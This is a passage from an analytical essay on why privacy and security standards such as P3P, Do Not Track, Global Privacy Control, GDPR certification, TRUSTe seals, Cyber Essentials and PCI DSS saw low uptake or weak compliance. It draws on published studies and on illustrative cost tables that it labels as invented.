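A website described its data practices in a machine-readable file. It could also send a compact version of this policy with each cookie, using codes of three or four letters. The code OUR, for instance, meant that only the site and its agents would receive the data. The browser compared the codes with the user's privacy settings and accepted or blocked the cookie. Microsoft's Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, by default blocked third-party cookies that came without a compact policy.

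This gave advertising networks a reason to send codes but little reason to make them accurate. In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about 34 per cent. Some were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites used the same invalid policy, which web developers had recommended to each other as a way round Internet Explorer's cookie blocking. Of all the invalid policies, 98 per cent got their cookies past the browser's default settings. The study's software could detect only codes that were malformed or contradicted each other, so it would have missed false policies that were well formed, and the true share of misleading policies may have been higher.

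Internet Explorer checked whether a site had a P3P policy but could not check what the site did with the data. Honest sites had trouble too. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025) note in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* that the format was complex to write and that browsers supported it inconsistently. P3P never became widespread, and its backers eventually abandoned it.

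### Do Not Track

Do Not Track (DNT), which emerged in 2009, was much simpler. A user ticked a box in the browser, which then added the line "DNT: 1" to every request for a page. The line meant that the user did not want to be tracked. Websites and advertising networks that received it were supposed to stop tracking that person, but the browser could not force them to.

Most major browsers let users send a Do Not Track signal, but no law required anyone to obey it. California came closest in 2013, when it required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, though a site could comply by stating that it did not respond.

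The standard also left "tracking" for companies and regulators to define. Advertisers argued over whether the word covered counting visitors or only building profiles, then cited the disagreement as a reason to ignore the signal. Microsoft gave them another reason in 2012 by turning DNT on by default in Internet Explorer. Advertisers said the signal now expressed Microsoft's preference rather than the user's. The objection was partly self-serving, but data protection authorities had made the same one two years earlier about browsers that accepted cookies by default.

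Twitter and Pinterest were among the few large services that honoured Do Not Track, and Twitter stopped in 2017. The W3C group working on the standard closed in January 2019 because few companies had adopted it and the group saw no sign that more would. Browser makers have since been removing the setting.

Unlike digital signatures, Do Not Track (DNT) had plenty of users, but it failed on the counterpart condition. A website that obeyed the signal gave up advertising revenue, attracted few extra visitors and avoided no penalty, so B and pF were close to zero while C was not.

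### Banners without a way to say no

Compliance with the GDPR's consent rules can be checked by looking at a site's cookie banner. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the 680 sites among the United Kingdom's 10,000 most popular that used ready-made banners from one of the five leading suppliers, known as consent management platforms. It tested whether visitors had to take some action to consent, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the optional boxes started out unticked. Only 11.8 per cent of the sites passed all three of these minimal tests. More than half had pre-ticked boxes, and about 13 per cent let visitors refuse everything as easily as they could accept.

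The 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues is far larger. Their software visited the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 31 European countries, and the final sample had 254,148 sites. It found consent banners on 67 per cent of them. Only 15 per cent of the banners were minimally compliant, and the others failed mostly because they offered no option to reject. The earlier figure of 11.8 per cent covered one country and a handful of banner suppliers, so the small rise is weak evidence of progress. The new results are fairly strong evidence that the problem persisted five years later.

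Passing these tests doesn't prove that a site obeys the law, either, because it can show a reject button that meets them and still set tracking cookies when someone rejects them.

### Why a defective banner pays

Complying with consent rules only in form can be the cheapest choice for a website. In a 2020 experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, so this is only a rough estimate of how much consent a site loses by showing the button.

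Suppose a site has a million visitors a year and earns an extra €0.05 from each one who accepts tracking. If everyone accepts when there is no reject button and 22 per cent refuse when there is one, the button costs the site 220,000 × €0.05, or €11,000 a year. Suppose also that banner software costs €500, the fine for breaking the rules is €100,000, and a site with no banner is much more likely to attract a complaint than a site with a bad one. All these numbers are invented except the 22-point drop in acceptance.

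| Choice | Software | Lost advertising | Yearly chance of a fine | Expected fine | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No banner | €0 | €0 | 15% | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Banner without a reject button | €500 | €0 | 2% | €2,000 | €2,500 |
| Banner with a reject button | €500 | €11,000 | 0% | €0 | €11,500 |

The defective banner is by far the best option financially, because it removes most of the risk of a fine and keeps all of the revenue. The site would switch to a proper banner only if the chance of a fine for a defective one rose above 11 per cent, because at that point the expected loss from a €100,000 fine equals the €11,000 that the button costs.

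Not every site owner makes this calculation. Nouwens and colleagues report that banner suppliers make the "questionable claim" that installing their product ensures compliance, and a small business may well believe it. Regulators' guidance is also inconsistent. The French authority treats closing a banner as a refusal, but the Swedish one does not. The Danish authority considers a green "accept" button an improper nudge. But neither the suppliers' claims nor the inconsistent guidance explains why so many banners have no reject option.

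Regulators can readily detect violations. The software used in the 2025 study checked a quarter of a million sites, and its developers offer it to regulators as an online service. The chance of a fine under this part of the law is low because authorities open few cases.

### What happened after the French fines

France has gone further than most countries in enforcing cookie consent rules. In December 2021 its data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It gave both companies three months to fix this, after which they would owe €100,000 for each day of delay. In April 2022 Google began adding a one-click "reject all" button to its search engine and YouTube, first in France and then across Europe.

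The fine clearly changed Google's behaviour, but it is doubtful that it changed any other company's. Nouwens and colleagues looked at 31 countries and found little evidence that regulators' guidance and fines had affected compliance rates. Parker and Nielsen's point that people learn from action against their peers may explain part of this. A regional newspaper or a furniture shop probably doesn't regard Google as a peer, and it can learn little about its own risk from Google's €150 million fine.

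Banner suppliers look like a better target for regulators. They provide 67 per cent of all banners, and three organisations hold 37 per cent of the market. The choice of supplier accounts for 18 per cent of the variation in compliance. If a supplier made the reject button standard in its templates, thousands of sites would get one at their next update. A site could still pick a laxer supplier, so regulators would have to pursue several at once.

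### Global Privacy Control and the effect of a legal duty

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works almost exactly like DNT. The browser adds one line to each request to signal that the user opts out. The important difference is that businesses covered by California's privacy law have had to honour GPC since January 2021. Colorado followed in 2024, Connecticut and New Jersey in 2025 and Oregon in 2026, according to Zimmeck and colleagues. These laws also define the signal to mean that the business may not sell the user's personal information or share it for targeted advertising.

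The duty to honour Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals had no immediate effect. In February 2021 fewer than ten websites had adopted GPC. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) reports repeated visits to about 25,000 popular sites. In November 2022, 212 of the 2,429 sites with a link for opting out of data sales (about 9 per cent) honoured GPC. A year later, 814 of the 2,987 sites with some way to opt out (about 27 per cent) honoured it. The two percentages cover different groups of sites, so the increase is approximate.

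Between those counts, a stricter version of California's law had taken effect. The state had also begun to enforce the duty, with a $1.2 million settlement against the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022. It isn't possible to say which mattered more. As an unwelcome side effect of the stricter law, some sites removed their opt-out links, most without replacing them.

The most detailed compliance figures come from Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. They sent the Global Privacy Control signal to 11,708 sites and checked the codes that sites use to record whether a visitor has opted out. Among sites that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one of these codes, 44 per cent recorded the opt-out correctly in December 2023, 43 per cent in February 2024 and 45 per cent in April 2024.

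Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell data used any of these codes. An outsider could not tell from the codes whether the rest complied, as with the silent employers in New York. Overall compliance was between about 15 per cent, if none of the rest honoured GPC, and about 82 per cent, if all did. The codes also show what a site recorded about a visitor, which may differ from what it did with the data.

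A more recent audit by the company webXray points towards the lower end. Most of the popular websites it tested still tracked people who had opted out, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. Some of those sites used banners that Google had certified, but the banners still let Google's own cookies through. WebXray sells its software to lawyers who sue over privacy violations, so it has an interest in finding violations.

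Sites have still honored GPC far more than DNT, most likely because they have a legal duty to do so. GPC also has an agreed legal meaning, which DNT never had, but a definition alone would not have made sites give up revenue. The comparison suggests that a legal duty to honor a signal can raise compliance from almost none to partial, and that raising it further takes regular enforcement. In 2025 California reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health publisher Healthline, the state's largest under its privacy law until then, and joined Colorado and Connecticut in a sweep of websites.

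Few users have turned on Global Privacy Control (GPC) so far, because many browsers lack it. In a survey reported in *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94 per cent of participants said they would turn it on. From 1 January 2027, California will require browser makers to include an opt-out setting. As more users send opt-out signals, every site that obeys them will lose more revenue, so the pressure to ignore them will grow.

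### Should the banners go?

Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, wants to abolish cookie banners. People click whatever gets them to the page, so their consent means nothing, and the banners slow down reading and waste energy. Klonick also argues that governments can point to the banners as proof that they have acted, while companies that have found a cheap way to comply don't want to reopen the question. A useless rule can therefore survive for decades and keep better ones off the agenda.

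The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, blames the tracking industry for the same banners. It says only 3 to 10 per cent of people want tracking, but hidden "no" buttons and pre-ticked boxes push consent rates as high as 90 per cent. Noyb considers the consent requirement sound and argues that companies have sabotaged it while regulators have done too little to stop them. Noyb campaigns on one side of this dispute, but the studies of missing reject buttons support its account of how sites behave.

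Better enforcement would address only part of Klonick's complaint. Even if every banner had a large and honest reject button, people would still have to press it on site after site. Zimmeck and colleagues make the same point about fatigue and favour automated signals.

Klonick is less convincing on technology, arguing that banners regulate the wrong thing because advertisers have moved on to methods such as fingerprinting, which identifies a device from details like its screen size and installed fonts. But the 2009 rule applies to reading information from a device by any method, and Nouwens and colleagues list fingerprinting among the practices it covers. Advertisers who switched methods were still subject to the law but went unnoticed, which is again a failure of enforcement.

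The disagreement is about what would replace the banners. If the EU dropped both the banners and the consent requirement, sites could track people more freely until lawmakers agreed on something better, which might take years. Klonick accepts that risk because the present system blocks reform anyway. The Knight Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* takes a third view, that no version of individual consent can work. It calls consent a "fig leaf" for compliance, since a person choosing from a fixed set of options cannot change how companies share data. That criticism also applies to browser signals, although they at least spare people from going through the options.

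### The EU's attempt to replace the banner

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own browser signal as part of a Digital Omnibus on data rules, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. A new Article 88a would have moved most cookie rules into the GDPR. Article 88b would have required websites, except those of news media, to respect a choice users set once in the browser. Unlike GPC, the signal would have let people consent to particular sites and purposes.

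Google asked the Commission to delete Article 88b. Its position paper, quoted in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026), called browser signals a "proven-failed architecture." Browser signals have failed before, but no law required anyone to obey Do Not Track, and Article 88b would have created that obligation.

The member states' governments, in the Council of the EU, sided with Google on this point. Germany and France had warned of harm to the European economy, and the Council removed Article 88b from its draft in June 2026. In September, nineteen organisations, businesses and academics wrote to ask for it back, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). They otherwise opposed the package. One of them, European Digital Rights, objects to Article 88a because it would weaken the protection of people's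 devices.

On 21 October the EU Council agreed a negotiating position that keeps the present consent rule but lists six purposes for which sites need no consent, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). These include counting visitors and measuring adverts matched only to the page they appear on. If a visitor refuses consent, the site would have to wait four months before asking again. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and Germany considered three months long enough.

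The Council's version would remove banners from sites that only count their audience. Sites that track people for advertising, which gain the most from leaving out the reject button, would keep theirs. The episode supports Klonick's view that industry prefers a system it knows. It also shows why Klonick's opponents are wary of abolishing banners first, since the member states did not accept even a replacement that the Commission backed.

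The European Parliament could still restore Article 88b. It plans to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiations with the Council. Its two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagree about the whole package, as Ströbele Romero reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants "a real deregulation agenda". In the meantime, European websites can treat a GPC signal as a refusal and show no banner, but they are not required to.

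## Voluntary certification schemes with few certificates

Some of the websites that ignored opt-out signals used consent banners that Google had certified. A certificate should save people from examining a company themselves, because an outside body has already done it. Governments have set up voluntary certification schemes for privacy and security, hoping that companies would join for the commercial advantage. Hardly any companies have joined several of these schemes.

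### How a certification scheme works

Certification under the EU's GDPR has a typical design. A scheme owner, often a certification company, writes the criteria that applicants have to meet. A national data protection authority approves the criteria after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes all the national authorities. Some criteria cover a single country, while others qualify for a European Data Protection Seal valid across the EU.

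Certifiers are checked too, through accreditation, which is an official decision that a certifier is competent and independent enough to issue certificates. An accredited certifier assesses an applicant by reading its documents, questioning its staff and testing its systems. Under *Article 42 Certification*, the GDPR's main provision on the subject, the applicant must provide all the information and access the assessment requires. An applicant that passes receives a certificate and may display the scheme's mark.

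The certificate lasts three years at most. A company can renew it by showing that it still meets the criteria, and the certifier or the authority must withdraw it if the company no longer does. Withdrawals keep the mark meaningful, but certifiers usually depend on fees from the companies they certify, so they lose a customer each time they withdraw a certificate.

### What a company gains

A certification mark may bring in customers. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites research on price comparison sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing buyers. Certification under one GDPR scheme can also allow companies abroad to receive personal data from the EU, which restricts sending it to countries with weaker protection. If a certified company breaks the GDPR, the authority must take the certificate into account when it sets the fine.

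All of these count toward B in the decision rule for optional schemes, B > C + L. The low number of certificates suggests that B has been too small for most companies.

### How many have joined

The EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, the official register for the GDPR, has 17 entries, one of which only extends another scheme to companies outside Europe. The register doesn't list the companies certified under each scheme, so the uptake rate is unknown, but it is almost certainly tiny. Even if every entry had produced 1,000 certificates, which seems generous, they would cover less than 0.06 per cent of the EU's more than 30 million businesses.

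The Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) are an international scheme for companies that move personal data between countries. Asia-Pacific governments endorsed the original version in 2011. A separate body, the Global CBPR Forum, launched a worldwide version in June 2025 (*The Global CBPR and Global PRP System Are Now Live*, 2025). Outside certifiers called accountability agents assess applicants.

According to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026), about 100 companies held certificates at the launch, covering more than 2,000 entities. Participation grew by 30 per cent in nine months, to about 130 companies by March 2026. Most of the first 100 had presumably transferred from the older version, since companies could hardly have passed an assessment on the day the scheme opened. If so, it took well over a decade to reach this number. Nobody publishes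 a count of the companies that could use the scheme, but if there were only 10,000 in all the member countries, 130 would be 1.3 per cent.

The Forum has since made the certificate more useful. Japan, Singapore, Bermuda and the Dubai International Financial Centre now recognise it as a legal mechanism for sending data abroad. It will also become harder to get, because the number of requirements will rise from 50 to 57 in April 2027, with additions on risk assessment and breach reporting. Certified companies have until their next recertification to meet the new requirements, according to *Updates to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules System Strengthen Global Interoperability*.

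The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 created a register of data altruism organisations. These are non-profit bodies that collect data volunteered by people or companies for purposes such as medical research. According to the Austrian government's *Registration of a data altruism organisation in the Austrian register*, an applicant must be independent of any profit-making body, keep its data altruism work separate from its other activities, and comply with an EU rulebook within 18 months of the rulebook's entry into force.

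Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), described the scheme before that rulebook existed and named DATALOG, a non-profit from Barcelona, as one of the pioneers on the EU register. The register had already been open for three years, so the word "pioneers" suggests that it is probably short. The Spanish government's *National Public Register of Recognised Data Altruism Organisations* records no revocations, but this offers little reassurance if almost nobody has joined. The uptake rate can't be calculated because non-profits can collect donated data without registering, and nobody counts the ones that do this.

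The European Commission has proposed repealing the Data Governance Act and moving its rules on data altruism into the Data Act. The proposal is part of the same Digital Omnibus on data that contained the browser signal for cookies.

### Why companies stay out

A GDPR certificate does not reduce a company's responsibility for complying with the GDPR. It can even increase the company's regulatory risk, because the certifier has to tell the data protection authority why it granted or withdrew a certificate. Losing a certificate therefore brings a company to the regulator's attention, which it could have avoided by never applying. Lawmakers could protect certified companies from liability, as some American AI bills would, but a careless certifier would then be protecting companies that didn't deserve it.

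Companies also had to wait four years for a certification scheme they could apply to. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and Luxembourg's authority adopted the first national scheme in May 2022. The first European seal, Europrivacy, followed that October. In the meantime, companies found other ways to show customers that they complied.

Certification costs small firms the most relative to their size, because much of the work is the same for any company. If preparing for an assessment takes 30 days of staff time, that is more than 1 per cent of a ten-person firm's working year but about 0.01 per cent of a thousand-person firm's. Large companies have more systems to assess, so the real gap is narrower, but their costs are unlikely to be a hundred times higher than a small firm's.

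A firm might still pay if its customers asked for the mark. *Data Protection Certification Mechanisms*, a study of the GDPR's certification rules, lists endorsement by authorities, reputation, economic considerations and quality among the factors that drive uptake. Buyers have little reason to ask for a mark that few suppliers hold, so a new scheme has the same critical-mass problem as the signing card.

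Many business customers already ask for a different certificate or report. A company choosing a cloud supplier will often want a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls. Neither proves compliance with the GDPR, but a supplier that has one gains less from adding a GDPR certificate, much as bank customers with a working password gained little from a signing card.

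It is hard to say which of these causes matters most, because GDPR certification has suffered from all of them at once. The CBPR scheme may provide a partial test. If companies held back because certificates lacked legal recognition, the number of certificates should grow faster in Japan and Singapore than in countries that have not recognised them. So far the scheme has grown by about 30 companies, which is too few to tell.

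### When the wrong companies apply

Small certification schemes sometimes attract mostly the companies they should screen out, a problem economists call adverse selection. A small scheme could still be useful if its certificates went to the best companies.

The table uses invented numbers for a market of 1,000 online shops, 900 honest and 100 dishonest. Most honest shops have regular customers and little need for a seal, so only 90 apply. Dishonest shops depend on strangers who want reassurance, so 40 apply. The table compares a certifier that approves everyone with one that catches 90 per cent of dishonest applicants.

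| Group | Honest | Dishonest | Share dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a seal, no checks | 90 | 40 | 31% |
| Without a seal, no checks | 810 | 60 | 7% |
| With a seal, strict checks | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Without a seal, strict checks | 810 | 96 | 11% |

If the certifier does no checks, a shopper would be safer avoiding every shop that has a seal. Edelman derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A seal is good news only if

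P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A trustworthy site must be more likely to have the seal than an untrustworthy one. Without checks, 10 per cent of honest shops and 40 per cent of dishonest ones have it. To bring the second figure down to 10 per cent, the certifier has to reject three-quarters of the dishonest applicants, so catching half would not be enough.

Edelman suggests two reasons why worthless seals survive, even though shoppers should eventually notice and shops should then stop paying for them. Some shoppers learn slowly, so the good reputation of a scheme's first members keeps helping later, worse ones. Others never learn, and if there are enough of them, the seal stays profitable.

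### The TRUSTe seals

Edelman's data came from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites in the 2000s. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

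The sample was about 529,000 of the most popular websites, as measured by a large US internet provider. TRUSTe had certified 924 of them as of January 2006. Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

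SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of certified sites untrustworthy (50 of 924), more than twice the 2.5 per cent rate among other sites (13,148 of 528,457). The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. Edelman (2011) repeated the finding in a journal article, *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. This fits the idea that a scheme builds its reputation on good early members. However, Edelman had no ratings from the 1990s and had to assume that sites behaved then as they did in 2006.

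The 3.4 per cent covers TRUSTe's whole membership, while the 5.4 per cent in the headline result covers only members among the most popular sites. The whole membership still does worse than the uncertified sites in the sample, but by less than a factor of two. This comparison is rough because the uncertified sites were all popular ones.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local bureau and examined them in detail. SiteAdvisor rated three of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the sample untrustworthy, about 1 per cent. With so few sites, the advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the advantage also held among complex sites, but the printed estimate for those sites is negative, so there is only weak evidence that the stricter seal identified better websites.

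Strict scrutiny also kept the number of certificates low. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. The same organisation's Reliability seal, which involved less scrutiny, had about 50,000 members. Those members were somewhat less trustworthy than the holders of the privacy seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. But in the invented market above, a 12 per cent failure rate would remove only 16 of the 130 applicants. Even if all 16 were dishonest, another 24 dishonest applicants would get the seal, and the seal would still be a bad sign.

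TRUSTe also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named, FunWebProducts, was on its customer list by mistake and had never held a seal. Two others had left the programme. Removing one site from the 924 barely changes the result, though the list may contain other such errors.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. TRUSTe certified how a website handled personal information and at that time set no limits on the software a site offered or the amount of email it sent. A site could therefore keep every promise to TRUSTe and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. TRUSTe added that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards distrust. Edelman accepts that the measures differ but argues that users take a seal as a sign of generally good business practices. That seems right about users, so the study tests whether the seal helped the public rather than whether TRUSTe applied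 its own rules.

TRUSTe's members also tended to run complex sites, which might fail automated tests more often simply because there is more to test. Edelman therefore compared only sites with downloads or email forms. The estimated effect was about half as large but still statistically significant. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor had a commercial interest in showing that its ratings could detect problems that seals did not reveal.

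The study cannot show why certified sites were worse. Bad sites may have sought out the seal, or companies may have grown careless once they had it. A later FTC case supports the criticism of TRUSTe's checking. In 2014 the FTC alleged that in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe had failed to carry out the yearly recertification it promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

### A certificate that buyers ask for

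The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme covers five basic protections against cyber attacks: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control over user accounts and protection from malware. The government launched it in 2014 and soon made it a condition of some public contracts. For the standard certificate, a company fills in a self-assessment and a certifier verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical audit. Both certificates last 12 months, according to the government's *Cyber Essentials management information* (2024).

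Certifiers issued 46,245 standard Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to June 2026, about 20 per cent more than the year before. Of these, 15,185 also led to a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate. The figures come from CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which divides official certificate counts by the number of private businesses with employees.

| Size of business | Certificates | Businesses | Share |
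|---|---|---|---|
| Large (250 or more employees) | 4,302 | 8,335 | 51.6% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 9,151 | 38,435 | 23.8% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 16,237 | 220,085 | 7.4% |
| Micro (under 10) | 16,555 | 1,150,875 | 1.4% |
| All | 46,245 | 1,417,730 | 3.3% |

These shares are probably somewhat too high, because a large organisation may hold several certificates and the certificate counts include public bodies and charities, which the business counts exclude. CyberSmart also has an interest in the scheme's success because it sells help with certification. Even so, Cyber Essentials is growing and has reached far more companies than the CBPR scheme. The *Cyber Essentials brochure* from the NCSC, the government cyber security centre that owns the scheme, gives 37,298 standard certificates for the year to March 2025.

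Government purchasing explains only part of this. Applicants state why they want a certificate, and in the four quarters to June 2026 about 11 per cent cited a government contract. Another 12 per cent cited a commercial contract, and about 5 per cent named a regulator, an insurer or a grant. The most common reason, at 40 per cent, was to give customers confidence. CyberSmart counts this reason as voluntary but points out that firms giving it may be responding to pressure that isn't written into a contract.

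Public contracts may have mattered more at the start, by creating a group of holders and making the name familiar to other buyers. The available figures begin in 2023, which is too late to test this. Cyber Essentials had other advantages over GDPR certification. It was one scheme instead of 17, it was open from the beginning, and a firm could get the basic certificate without an audit.

The gap between large and micro firms could arise because cost falls hardest on small firms, or because large firms are more likely to have customers who ask for a certificate. A hairdresser with three employees, for example, does not bid for tenders. Most firms that join stay, since renewals in the second quarter of 2026 equalled about 85 per cent of the certificates issued a year earlier.

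The UK government now wants large companies to require Cyber Essentials certification from their suppliers. In the spring, its technology ministry, DSIT (2026), announced a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge that commits signatories to doing so across their supply chains. CyberSmart, a founding signatory, describes a looser promise to require certification where the risk warrants it. If the pledge works, the share of small and micro firms with a certificate should rise faster than before.

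It is unclear whether the standard certificate suffers from adverse selection. Like TRUSTe's seal, it starts from the applicant's own answers. But a firm that needs the certificate for a contract has a reason to apply whether its security is good or bad, so certificate holders should be a less skewed group than firms that seek certification on their own initiative.

### The Cyber Trust Mark

The United States has a security label for connected home devices such as cameras and baby monitors, called the Cyber Trust Mark, but no products carry it yet. The Biden administration announced the label in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the rules in March 2024. The FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) made the scheme voluntary, with substantial support from commenters. One trade association argued that the scheme had to be voluntary to gain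 momentum.

The FCC put private companies in charge of certifying products and chose one of them, UL Solutions, to lead the others and propose the technical standards. In June 2025 it paused the programme because UL had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in China. UL stepped down on 19 December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). The FCC chose the non-profit ioXt Alliance to replace UL in April 2026. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), ioXt will receive no federal money and the certifying companies will share its costs.

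The FCC (2026) had conditionally approved 11 certifiers by January 2026, and *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) added two more in August. But they had nothing to certify against, because the security requirements, the test methods and the public registry of products were all still unsettled at the end of October, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026).

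On 27 October the FCC asked for comments on how to run the scheme, including the label's design, complaints and checks on products already on sale. Comments are due by 23 December. One dispute is over how often certificates must be renewed. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), an industry and stakeholder committee wanted certificates to last five years to limit the burden on manufacturers, while FCC staff prefer three because threats change quickly. A shorter term would make joining more expensive, but a buyer could learn little about a camera's security from a five-year-old certificate.

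Taking part also carries legal risk for manufacturers. The FCC declined to give participants a safe harbour or to override state law, so a company whose labelled camera gets hacked could have the label used against it in court. Wiley advises companies to weigh that risk against any sales advantage from the label.

Olivia Trusty, the FCC commissioner in charge, hopes that products with the Cyber Trust Mark will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). A large buyer may then require the mark, as one did with Cyber Essentials. In June 2025 the president ordered the agencies that write federal purchasing rules to require the mark on connected consumer devices from 4 January 2027. On the FCC's present timetable, no device will be able to carry the mark by that date.

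## Testing the causes against laws that were used

Each explanation so far, from missing standards to unwilling banks, fits the laws and schemes that failed. But laws that people do use may have the same weaknesses, so this fit does not prove that the weaknesses caused the failures.

Suppose eight out of ten unused technology laws are too complicated for a non-specialist to follow. Complexity looks like the cause until someone checks ten well-used laws and finds that eight of those are just as complicated. This is a selection problem: anyone who studies only failures cannot tell what sets them apart. A feature helps explain non-use only if

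P(feature | unused) > P(feature | used)

To help explain why laws go unused, a feature has to be more common among unused laws than among used ones. A single law whose use changes over time is a better test, because most of its features stay the same.

### Website certificates

HTTPS encrypts the connection to a website and relies on the server certificates that banks were already installing in the 1990s. The pressure to adopt it came mainly from browser makers, not legislators.

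In 2015, 30 to 45 per cent of page visits in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS. By about 2020, the share was 95 to 99 per cent, according to Thompson, Acer and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security (*HTTPS by default*, 2025). In late 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began giving away the certificates that HTTPS requires, and from 2018 Chrome put the words "Not secure" beside the address of every unencrypted page. HTTPS became almost free to adopt in the same period that sites without it began to worry visitors, so the overall figures don't show how much each change contributed.

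Many of the remaining insecure visits go to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. A certification authority cannot issue a trusted certificate for these in the usual way, because thousands of networks use the same address and nobody owns it. Leaving out private sites raises the HTTPS share on Linux computers from 84 to nearly 97 per cent. Even within the same browser, HTTPS is therefore less common where certificates are hard to get, which is evidence for the readiness condition.

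Other insecure visits go to public addresses that immediately redirect to a secure page, so nobody has time to see the warning. Thompson and colleagues write that for many of the organisations responsible, switching is not especially hard but "simply has not received attention", which suggests that visible warnings mattered too. Google planned to close this gap in October 2026 by making Chrome ask permission before it first opens an insecure public site. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. In 2015 this setting would have interrupted people constantly, so it became practical only after most sites had switched.

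### The payment card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets 12 main requirements for businesses that handle card data. An industry council writes the standard, but card networks enforce it. According to Visa's *PCI DSS compliance*, the banks that process card payments are responsible for making sure their merchants comply.

In March 2006, only about 12 per cent of the largest US merchants had shown that they met the standard. That December, Visa announced deadlines backed by fines and financial incentives. Visa (2008) reported that the share had reached 77 per cent by the end of 2007, and that among medium-sized merchants it had risen from 15 to 62 per cent in a year.

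Visa charged a bank $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed the deadline, or $300,000 a year. New York can fine an employer more than that for going a year without a bias audit. But Visa knew which merchants had not validated and could bill their banks without waiting for a complaint, so the probability of a penalty, p, was close to one. For medium-sized merchants, the fines started only in January 2008, after most had complied. The threat of fines seems to have been enough for them, although Visa also credits its incentives and education.

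The pressure weakened as merchants got smaller and more numerous, because a card network can pursue its largest merchants one by one but not millions of small ones. Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015) gives validation rates of 95 per cent for the 476 largest merchants, 93 per cent for the next 1,088, and 67 per cent for 3,586 smaller online merchants. For the remaining five million or so, which handled about a third of Visa's transactions, it describes compliance only as "moderate", without a percentage.

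Passing the yearly assessment also doesn't mean staying compliant. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* covers interim checks made some months before the final assessment. The share of organisations meeting every requirement at these checks fell from 55.4 per cent in 2016 to 14.3 per cent in 2023, although nearly all had passed an earlier assessment. Full compliance is a harsh measure, since the average gap in 2023 was only 4.5 per cent of the required controls. Verizon, which sells security consulting, thinks preparation for a new version of the standard contributed to the fall. The weakest area was regular testing of systems and networks, which fewer than half of organisations had fully in place. Some businesses apparently neglect this work until an assessment is due.

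### The EU energy label

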